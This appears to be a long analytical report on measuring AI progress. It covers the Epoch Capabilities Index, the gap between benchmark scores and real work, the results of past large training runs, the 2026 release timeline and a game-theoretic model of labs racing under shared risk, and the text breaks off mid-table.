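A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a test should score 50%. A test's slope sets how quickly the score rises as ability increases. Epoch AI collects scores for many models on many tests, then fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

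Suppose that there are three tests, with difficulties of 130, 150 and 170, and that each has a slope of 0.1. Two models with abilities of 150 and 160 should get these scores:

| Ability | Easy test (130) | Medium test (150) | Hard test (170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 160 | 95% | 73% | 27% |

The same ten-point gain in ability raises the score by 7 percentage points on the easy test, 23 on the medium one and 15 on the hard one.

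Suppose the developer of a third model has published only its score on the hard test, which is 20%. Solving the formula for A gives 170 + ln(0.20 / 0.80) / 0.1, or about 156. This places the new model between the other two, even though it has no scores on the easy and medium tests. The index can compare models from different years in the same way, even when the old tests are too easy for the new models.

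The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Zero has no special meaning, so a model at 160 isn't twice as good as one at 80. In the example, one point multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.1, or 1.11, which would raise a score of 50% to 52.5%. Real tests have different slopes, so a point raises the odds by more than that on some and by less on others.

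The uncertainty can be large when a model has few scores. If the hard test has 100 questions, a model whose true score is 20% could easily get anything from 12% to 28% by chance, which corresponds to an ability from about 150 to 161. With nine tests of equal quality, the range would shrink to slightly less than two points either way. That is similar to the real index, where the two-point gap between o3 and o3-pro is within the margin of error. A one-point gap between two companies' top models is best read as a tie.

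If a company reports all its scores from a favorable setup, every score is too high, and averaging more tests doesn't correct the error. The index also gives each model a single ability score, so two models with very different strengths can score the same.

### In defense of benchmarks

Despite these faults, launch tables still provide some useful evidence. Astra beats Sol in 38 rows of OpenAI's table, on tasks as different as repairing software and reading sheet music. OpenAI chose the rows, and Sol beats Astra on at least one other test, GDPval-AA. Even so, a company could hardly find 38 tests that favor a model that wasn't better overall.

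Different collections of tests also produce similar rankings. OpenAI and Anthropic led ECI in mid-September and held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, although that index uses its own set of tests and a weighted average. Six different models came first on at least one of the index's nine tests, so any one test would have been a poor guide to the overall order.

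Some evidence also comes from outside the tests. Anthropic's internal version of ECI ranks seven recent Claude models in almost the same order as their pretraining losses, which don't depend on any benchmark.

Benchmarks are much less reliable for judging small differences between models than large ones. Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 in all nine rows of Anthropic's table, in one by more than ten points, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as performing at Fable 5.1's level on most work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports the company's explanation that small gaps in scores no longer reliably reflect differences in real use. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say this, because it also sells the more expensive Fable.

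### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to directly measure the difference between benchmark scores and real work. It gives models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October, with an average of 65%.

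The newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tied at the top of the ECI, but Fable scored higher on work tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models in November. Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

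Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can miss such weaknesses. Test designers usually want to measure progress over earlier models, so they don't check whether the work would satisfy an employer. They also favor tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train their models for the tests, as schools do with exams. Early opinions of GPT-6.2 Astra are consistent with this. Mowshowitz describes it as brilliant at extremely hard problems and bad at working out what the user wanted. Unlike a problem in a math benchmark, a request from a colleague often doesn't specify exactly what is wanted.

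The 17-point gap is not a reliable measure of the distance between the two models, because the tasks come from a single research organization and grading by hand leaves room for judgment. A law firm or a game studio could rank the models differently. ECI draws on far more tests, so it is probably the better measure of broad ability, while Epoch AI's tasks are closer to what a research employer would want to know.

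OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 points higher on the company's internal successor to GDPval, both tests of professional work. On Epoch AI's tasks, the two models have the same average, 65%. If Epoch AI used the same tasks and grading for both models, the improvement on OpenAI's chosen tests did not carry over to Epoch AI's tasks.

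## What earlier large compute increases delivered

Companies have been promoting very large training runs long enough for the resulting models to be checked. The most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that answer without long reasoning. A leading developer that releases a model six months after its last one therefore has to gain about 7 points to keep up with the 14-point trend.

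The ECI scores in this section use data from September 1, 2026, unless stated otherwise. Scores for recent models are uncertain by two or three points either way. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces a new statistical method from November 4, so scores published since then may not match these.

In the table, "developer" marks a compute figure that comes from the company, and "outside" marks anyone else's estimate.

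| Model | What grew | Gain over predecessor | Standing at release | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Opus, 2024 | Model size, no figure | No score | Unknown | Anthropic never released it |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 2025 | No figure | 2.9 ECI | 7 points behind OpenAI's o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro followed within two months |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 10× the compute of Grok 2 (developer), 10× to 15× (outside) | 8.3 ECI | 3.6 points behind o1 | Grok 4 followed in July 2025 |
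| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 3× to 10× the compute of GPT-4 (outside) | 8.3 ECI over GPT-4o | 5 points behind o1 | OpenAI withdrew it from its API in July 2025 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, announced April 2025 | 1.4× the compute of Llama 3.1-405B (outside, from the developer's parameters and tokens) | No score | Ahead of GPT-4.5 on some tests, according to Meta | Meta never released it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No developer figure, 5e26 to 1e27 FLOP (outside) | About 8 AECI, or 5.8 above trend | No independent score | Restricted release, then Claude Fable 5 in June |
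| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | New base model, no figure | 2.2 ECI | First among public models | GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | More than 100,000 GPUs (developer), at most 1e27 to 2e27 FLOP in pretraining (outside) | 0.3 or 6 points on two versions of the Artificial Analysis index | First on ECI, behind or level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
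| Grok 4.8, November 2026 | No figure | No score | "Not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Musk | Still unreleased on November 10 |

### The reported slowdown of late 2024

In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that large training runs at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all disappointed. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* quotes the main points: a coming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations, the release of Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped, and OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on earlier models much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

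The research firm SemiAnalysis disagreed about Claude. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that it performed as well as its size predicted. By their account, Anthropic did not release the model but used it to produce training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers, so Sonnet improved while costing about the same to run. This is plausible because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell the large model if most of its ability could be transferred to the small one.

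Understanding AI replies that both accounts could be true. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription, which suggests that some customers would pay a lot for a much better model. If Opus had been dramatically better than Sonnet, Anthropic could have sold it at a high price. This is a good argument, but a company short of chips might hold back even a model that customers want.

Sonnet's scores are consistent with the claim that Opus was used to teach it. Its score rose 4.3 points in four months, from 130.0 for the June 2024 version to 134.3 for the October version, when similar models were gaining about two. But the October score could be anywhere from 130 to 139, and no outsider has tested Opus.

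OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. An older edition of Epoch AI's index gives scores of 104.6 for InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, 125.8 for GPT-4 and 137.2 for GPT-4.5. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was therefore only about half the gain from InstructGPT to GPT-4. However, the increase in compute was also smaller. GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, whereas GPT-4.5 took only three times the compute of GPT-4 by Epoch AI's estimates, or roughly ten times according to Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. Even with Karpathy's figure, the gain per tenfold increase in compute was about 11 points both times.

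This comparison is rough, because InstructGPT's score has a margin of error about 32 points wide and two years of better methods also helped GPT-4.5. It still suggests that people were disappointed in Orion partly because they expected another jump like GPT-4's from a much smaller increase in compute.

Google's result looks worse. Gemini 2.0 Pro, probably the model Bloomberg had described, scores 135.6, slightly below the 135.8 of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model released the same day. Google recovered quickly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before answering and scores 144.6.

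### Grok 3 and GPT-4.5

Grok 3 is the best-documented case, since outside estimates support xAI's claim of a tenfold increase. Epoch AI lists it as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the model advanced the state of the art "by ample margins" and called its performance an argument for massive pretraining.

Grok 3 scores 139.1 on ECI, 8.3 points above Grok 2. That is a big improvement for the six months between their launches. But the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released a month before Grok 3, scores 139.7. DeepSeek trained R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3e24 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 3.

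The comparison with R1 is a little unfair, because R1 reasons at length and the Grok 3 entry is probably for a version that didn't. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length either, scores 133.1, six points below Grok 3. In March 2025, DeepSeek released a version of V3 with the same base model and better post-training, and it scores 137.1. Grok 3 leads that version by only two points, which is within the margin of error, despite using a hundred times the compute.

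GPT-4.5 came out in the same month as Grok 3. It scores 137.6, well above GPT-4o but five points below o1. OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier, with a smaller base model than GPT-4.5 but more RL and longer reasoning.

Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* summarizes a discussion in which OpenAI's researchers said that further pretraining had become difficult because good training data was now the limit. They said they were "no longer compute constrained" on their best models, and they expected to make progress by getting models to learn more from the same text, in steps of 10% or 20%.

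GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use, at $150 per million output tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which had nearly the same ECI score and cost $8. OpenAI then announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API in July. GPT-5, which probably took less training compute, followed in August with an ECI score of 150.

OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same later training as GPT-5. Epoch AI explains that scaling up this stage takes a lot of experimentation, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. GPT-4.5 may therefore have been a good base model that arrived before OpenAI was ready to make full use of it.

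### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while it was still training the model. Behemoth was a mixture-of-experts model with nearly two trillion parameters, almost five times as many as Llama 3.1-405B, but only 288 billion of them were active for each token. For 30 trillion training tokens, the usual formula gives 5.2e25 FLOP, just 1.4 times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B.

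Meta said that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 on several math and science tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that the company had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released it. Meta increased the compute by too little for Behemoth to be much evidence about the effect of ten times more, although people often cite the model as a failure of scaling.

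Behemoth helped train the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick scores 133.0, four points more than Llama 3.1-405B, and its training used about a seventeenth as much compute, not counting the compute used for Behemoth.

### Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 the leading developers had learned to apply RL to large base models. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* presented the spring releases from Anthropic and OpenAI as a test of how much more models could improve by getting bigger.

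Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, is the strongest evidence for scale. Anthropic fitted a straight line to its earlier models' scores on its own index, AECI, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. The line rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Mythos Preview's score as 159.2. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only one point above the same line.

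But Anthropic didn't credit compute for the gain. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributes the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance", and declines to give details. This leaves open whether a larger training run contributed. The article suggests that it did, partly because leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus, but still considers the jump likely to be an outlier.

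Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, citing the risk of cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's data has no score for it. The nearest public substitute is Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class released in June. Fable 5 scores 162.5 on ECI, almost five points more than Opus 4.8, which was released twelve days earlier and scores 157.7. This is probably the best comparison available, since the same company made both models at nearly the same time. The gap suggests that a larger model helps, though the margins of error overlap slightly and Anthropic hasn't disclosed either model's size or compute.

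Fable 5 was much less exceptional when compared with the whole industry. It scored half a point above Epoch AI's trend line for the best models, which stood at 162.0 on the day Fable 5 was released. Six weeks later, Anthropic's Opus 5, from the smaller tier, scored 161.6.

GPT-5.5 came out in late April. According to AI Central's *A week of new models*, it was the first base model OpenAI had retrained from scratch since GPT-4.5, and the versions in between had only added further training to the same base. OpenAI's published losses don't quite fit this account, since they began to improve with GPT-5.3. Either way, GPT-5.5 was almost certainly Spud, the model Greg Brockman had promoted as "a new pre-train".

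GPT-5.5, built on a new base model, kept OpenAI on the ECI trend without moving it far ahead. It scored 2.2 points higher than GPT-5.4, released seven weeks earlier, when the trend alone would have added 1.9. Measured from GPT-5.2, the gain was 5.4 points, compared with 5.1 from the trend. GPT-5.5 also took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 60 points, three more than its closest rivals. OpenAI doubled the price per token, but AI Central reports that the model used about 40% fewer tokens, so running the index cost only about 20% more.

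When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). The independent indexes gave conflicting results on this, as the table shows. Astra costs $50 per million output tokens, up from $30 for Sol, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

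OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later. Early feedback on the new version was mostly negative, according to thezvi, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the company had more to do to make its models "nice to work with".

### Grok 4.8 and the largest cluster

SpaceXAI's recent models are the usual counterexample to the claim that scale makes models better. The company's Colossus 2 is the world's largest AI data center, and its models have been growing. tbreak's *Grok 4.6 and 4.7* reported plans for a Grok 4.7 with 2.1 trillion parameters, up from 1.5 trillion.

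For a while this seemed to be working. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, five points more than Grok 4.5 got about a month earlier. That put it level with GPT-5.6 Sol and two points behind Claude Opus 5. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is less favorable, putting Grok 4.6 at 156.2, almost five points behind Sol and slightly behind Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese company with far less access to advanced chips.

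On November 10, a user on X asked Musk how the upcoming Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5. Musk answered, "Not as good. Opus 5.5 is a masterpiece." Company leaders rarely rank a rival's product above one they are about to launch, so the remark deserves some weight. According to IBTimes UK, Musk also expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but he offered no results to support the forecast.

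Grok 4.8 wasn't finished when Musk made the comparison. In a post quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, he said pretraining was complete, RL was under way and test scores were "starting to climb". SpaceXAI hasn't disclosed how much of its cluster it used for Grok 4.8, and Anthropic hasn't given a figure for Opus 5.5.

The Grok case shows that owning the most chips doesn't guarantee the best model, but it can't tell us what ten times the compute would have done for Grok. Mythos Preview is somewhat better evidence for scale than Grok 4.8 is against it, because Anthropic measured the gain, though it used its own index and didn't disclose the compute.

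### Why the record is weak evidence

The nine cases are a small sample, and only Grok 3 has both a compute multiple from the developer and independent scores for the old and new models. If we also accept outside estimates of the multiple, we can add GPT-4.5. Grok 3 gained 8.3 points with ten to fifteen times the compute of Grok 2, and GPT-4.5 gained 11.4 points on GPT-4 with three to ten times. GPT-4.5 probably gained more from a smaller increase because OpenAI had two years to improve its methods between the two models, while xAI had six months.

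Developers usually change several other things when they increase compute. For Grok 4.8, SpaceXAI cleaned up its fine-tuning data and rewrote its RL and inference software. For Astra, OpenAI used earlier models to help during training. Any of these changes could improve a model's score, or hold it back if the change went wrong.

With so few models, the estimate also depends heavily on where an analyst starts counting. Anthropic calculated how much faster its AECI scores were rising by the time of Mythos Preview. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster trend begins at Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 if it begins one model later, at Opus 4.6.

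The public record also leaves out many of the failures. If large runs improve on the previous model by 4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and companies release only the better half, the released models will show an average gain of about 7 points, nearly twice the true average. Companies also choose which compute figures to publish, and they have little reason to publicize a tenfold increase that didn't improve the model.

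Plotting score against compute can also understate what a large training run delivered. If SemiAnalysis is right, Claude 3.5 Opus was a success but never appeared on any index. Its benefit showed up instead as a higher score for Sonnet, a smaller model whose own training compute had hardly changed. Anyone reading the plot would then have credited better methods with a gain that came partly from a large training run. The same problem applies to Maverick, and to Opus 4.8 if it learned from a Mythos model.

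### What the cases still have in common

Every large model that has a score improved on the same company's previous one. This is less impressive because companies choose which models to release, but the pattern also holds for Orion and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which reporters had described as disappointments. The size of the improvement varied far too much to predict from the compute.

A larger base model took the lead only when its developer also had strong RL. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 both trailed o1, which had a smaller base model but more reasoning training. GPT-5.5 and Astra had extensive RL from the start, and each came first on at least one independent index. This pattern is fairly robust because it doesn't depend on exact compute figures. However, OpenAI may simply have improved at everything by 2026.

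Large models also seem to be useful for training smaller ones. Meta used Behemoth this way, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.5 Opus if SemiAnalysis is right. Neither company has sold its large model. When a developer trains a model ten times larger, customers may first notice the benefit in a cheaper model.

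## What a tenfold lead is worth in a race of rapid releases

Rivals keep improving while a company leads, so it helps to express the lead in months, whether that lead is ten times the compute or five more points on a benchmark index.

### Turning multiples into months

If a quantity grows by a steady factor each year, any multiple of it corresponds to a length of time:

months = 12 × ln(multiple) / ln(growth factor per year)

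| Multiple | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 13.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 3× | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10× | 20 months | 17 months | 11 months |
| 16× | 24 months | 21 months | 13 months |

Frontier training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, so a company that trains a model with ten times the compute of the one it released 17 to 20 months earlier has only kept pace.

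The last column, for effective compute, is better for judging a lead over a rival, because the rival improves its training methods as well as adding chips. By that measure, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 11 months.

An estimate for China is nearly the same. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the think tank IFP calculates that the top American labs have access to roughly 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, and that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP also estimates that Chinese labs make up about half of that lead through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. That would leave 6.5 months, close to the seven-month gap Epoch AI finds between Chinese models and the leaders. If distillation also made up half of the lead from ten times the compute, about five months would remain.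 Evidence on distillation is scarce, so the estimate of one half is rough.

Benchmark gains can also be converted into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index, the ECI, rises 14 points a year. At that rate, Grok 3's 8.3-point gain from using ten to fifteen times the compute would be worth seven months of progress.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on ECI when it came out on November 9, 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, or about four months of progress. Eight days later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. OpenAI had had more than eight days to close the gap, because GPT-6 Astra was already 67 days old when Fable 5.2 came out. Scores rise 2.6 points in that time at the trend rate, so about half of Fable's lead came from its later release. Each score is also uncertain by two or three points, so the true gap could be anywhere from one to seven months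 of progress.

The conversion from points to months also depends on the pace of progress. If the whole frontier sped up by the factor of 1.9 that METR measured at Anthropic, five points would be worth little more than two months.

### The releases of 2026

The table lists the main releases of the year, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic. It leaves out smaller updates.

| Date | Model | Time since the previous row |
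|---|---|---|
| Early February | Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| Early March | GPT-5.4 | 4 weeks |
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview, for about 40 partners | 5 weeks |
| April 16 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 days |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 | 7 days |
| April 24 | DeepSeek V4, preview | 1 day |
| May 28 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 weeks |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 12 days |
| About July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol, general release | 4 weeks |
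| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 2 weeks |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 6 weeks |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 days |
| Mid-October | First Gemini 4 model | 3 weeks |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4 weeks |
| Mid-November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About a week |
| November 18 | Gemini 4 Neon | A few days |

A new model arrived about every three weeks on average. OpenAI's flagships came 7, 11, 8 and 10 weeks apart. GPT-6 Astra held the top ECI score for 67 days, probably less time than OpenAI needed to train it.

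A lead in compute can last much longer than the lead of any one model, because the company can use the same chips to train the next one. However, Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos may have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that can't be sustained. If so, it gave Anthropic a head start that rivals can erase with one similar increase.

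The US government changed two of the dates. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the White House imposed export controls that shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Thezvi reports in *AI #173* that officials blamed a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which turned out to be asking Fable to fix insecure code. Later that month, the White House told OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that officials approved customers one at a time, partly because the government was still building its testing framework. Most customers got the model about two weeks later.

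A company can also be further ahead internally than its release dates suggest. Anthropic had Mythos in February, but most customers could not use a model of that class until June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the wait. ChinaTalk adds two months to its estimate of the American lead to account for such delays.

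### What a company gains by being early

In May, Second Thoughts described a feedback loop in which early success attracts investment, customers and talented staff, which make further success more likely. The same article shows that this loop can weaken quickly. Around the start of 2026, insiders nearly all agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead, especially in coding, but a few months later, with GPT-5.5 out, many of them were moving back to OpenAI's tools for coding and research. Customers who can switch models this easily will be as quick to leave a new leader as they were to try it.

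A company with a weak model can lose staff as well as customers. Second Thoughts says that engineers at Google DeepMind prefer Claude to Google's own tools, and that several reportedly threatened to leave if the company made them switch.

Investors care about the lead because it protects prices. SemiAnalysis describes the fear that open-weight models will stay close enough to the frontier, at a fraction of the cost, to turn AI models into a commodity. That would ruin the leading companies' profit margins. A compute announcement may reassure investors more than a benchmark score does, since rivals can match a score within weeks but need much longer to build a large data center. But rivals can sometimes rent one, as Anthropic did in the spring when it leased the Colossus 1 site from SpaceX. In *AI #167*, thezvi notes that this let Anthropic raise its usage limits immediately.

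UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, in the largest initial public offering in history. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". But when Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed its next training run, the shares rose about 7%. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement. Still, it suggests that investors didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

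There is less evidence on how rivals react. A claim of ten times more compute might persuade a small company to stop competing at the frontier, but a close rival is more likely to try to match it. Competition for staff can also spread good practices. Amodei says Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this effect but objects that Anthropic also races on capability, which pushes others to do the same. thezvi also argues that a company could set an example on safety from second place.

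### What speed does to testing

Fast releases leave outsiders little time to study one model before the next replaces it. In June, Anthropic proposed that leading developers publish a risk report at least every six months. OpenAI has averaged nine weeks between flagship models, so a report every six months would have to cover about three of them.

Testers outside the company can't do much about this, but a developer can decide to wait. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behavior matches what its developers intend). It is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors until 14 days after training ends. マイナビニュース's *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer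 to wait 60 to 90 days, which would give human researchers time to examine the new model.

At the usual rates of growth, these delays are small:

| Delay | ECI points | Growth in frontier training compute at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.5 | 1.06× |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 | 1.2× |
| 60 days | 2.3 | 1.3× |
| 90 days | 3.5 | 1.5× |

A six-week delay leaves a model 1.6 points behind, which is less than the margin of error on its score. Amodei nevertheless calls the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions are fair, since customers would hardly notice the difference but the company could easily lose first place.

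Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the run starts. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides which research counts. An independent evaluator with access to the company's plans could settle both questions, and Amodei has asked for laws that would require such access.

### A model of the race

Economists have long studied races in which the first to finish takes a prize. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies this idea to AI labs that also share the risk of a catastrophe. The model makes these assumptions:

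- Three labs have equal compute, which doubles every six months. Each puts a fixed share into capability research and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers.
- The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress is proportional to the square root of research compute. For the same compute, it is ten times as fast at the end as at the start, because AI helps with the research.
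- Danger rises with capability. Some of it comes from each month of having a powerful model in use, and some from each step to a stronger one. Safety research gradually reduces both kinds.
- A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.
- If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a prize worth half of the industry's final value. A lab that arrives earlier has better odds. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5.

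Each lab then chooses its research share to maximize

payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (basic value + prize × chance of winning)

The effects of one more month of delay show why the labs race. That month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard, H, by an amount V, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). If one rule slowed all the labs together, nobody's odds of winning would change. The only loss would come from the discount rate r, which is 0.25% a month, so the delay would be worthwhile whenever V exceeded 0.25%.

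A lab that slows down alone gets a much worse deal. Its own research causes only a third of the hazard, so it counts only V/3 as a benefit. It pays the discount and also loses some of its chance at the prize. With N labs, a prize share of π and a sensitivity to head starts of κ, it accepts the delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κπ(N − 1)/N, or V ≥ Nr + κπ(N − 1)

With three labs, π = 0.5 and κ = 7.5% a month, the right-hand side is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The month of delay has to reduce the hazard 33 times as much as it would have to under a common rule.

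| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
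| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% and the others are free to respond, the others slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed on September 29. It requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. Even if it made every lab raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs would race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%.

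Surprisingly, if every lab open-sourced its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, labs publish late or keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are inputs. Gan took them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that the labs would spend half of their compute on capability research. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this fast or face this much danger. If the risk at full speed is set to 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 4%, and the contest for the prize explains less than half of the difference on average, compared with about two thirds in the main case. The model also leaves out foreign rivals and the money labs earn from customers during the race. The common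 rule in the table would nearly halt capability research, which goes far beyond anything Amodei or OpenAI has proposed.

Although Gan gives every lab the same compute, the equation for arrival dates also works for a lab with m times as much as its rivals:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 / √m

The race takes T = 18 months with m = 1, and about 8 months with m = 10 and the same research share. The ten-month head start multiplies the leader's odds against each rival by 2.1 and raises its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 52%. In this model, ten times the compute is a big advantage, but the leader would still lose almost half the time.

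### Will compute leads fade?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that even an enormous lead in compute will eventually matter little. They compare a frontier developer, whose training compute grows fivefold a year, with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Each year, better chips give the meek developer 1.4 times as much compute for its money, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. Its effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year, while the frontier developer's grows 14-fold.

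The gap in prediction error between the two widens at first. Later, the frontier developer has so little reducible loss left that more compute barely helps, while the small developer is still improving. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155 for compute, the gap is widest after

ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3 years

and shrinks from then on. With the smaller exponent from the scaling law of 2020, this takes about ten years.

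If one company always has ten times the compute of another, the gap between their models' losses shrinks from the start. If both companies' effective compute grows 13.5 times a year, their models' reducible loss falls each year to 0.67 (13.5^−0.155) of its previous value, so the gap also shrinks by a third a year.

Gundlach and colleagues found that cheap models, priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, had moved closer to the best model on a large set of exam questions. But when they compared models by number of parameters instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

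A year later, the same research group qualified its argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that the gap must close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score capped at 100%. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, a function that grows extremely slowly. Otherwise the gap persists and may keep growing.

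The length of the tasks that a model can complete has no upper limit. If a model must get every step right and the chance of an error at each is ε, it can complete about 0.69/ε steps with a 50% chance of success. In the table, the leader always makes half as many errors per step as the follower:

| Errors per step, follower and leader | Success on a 20-step task | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
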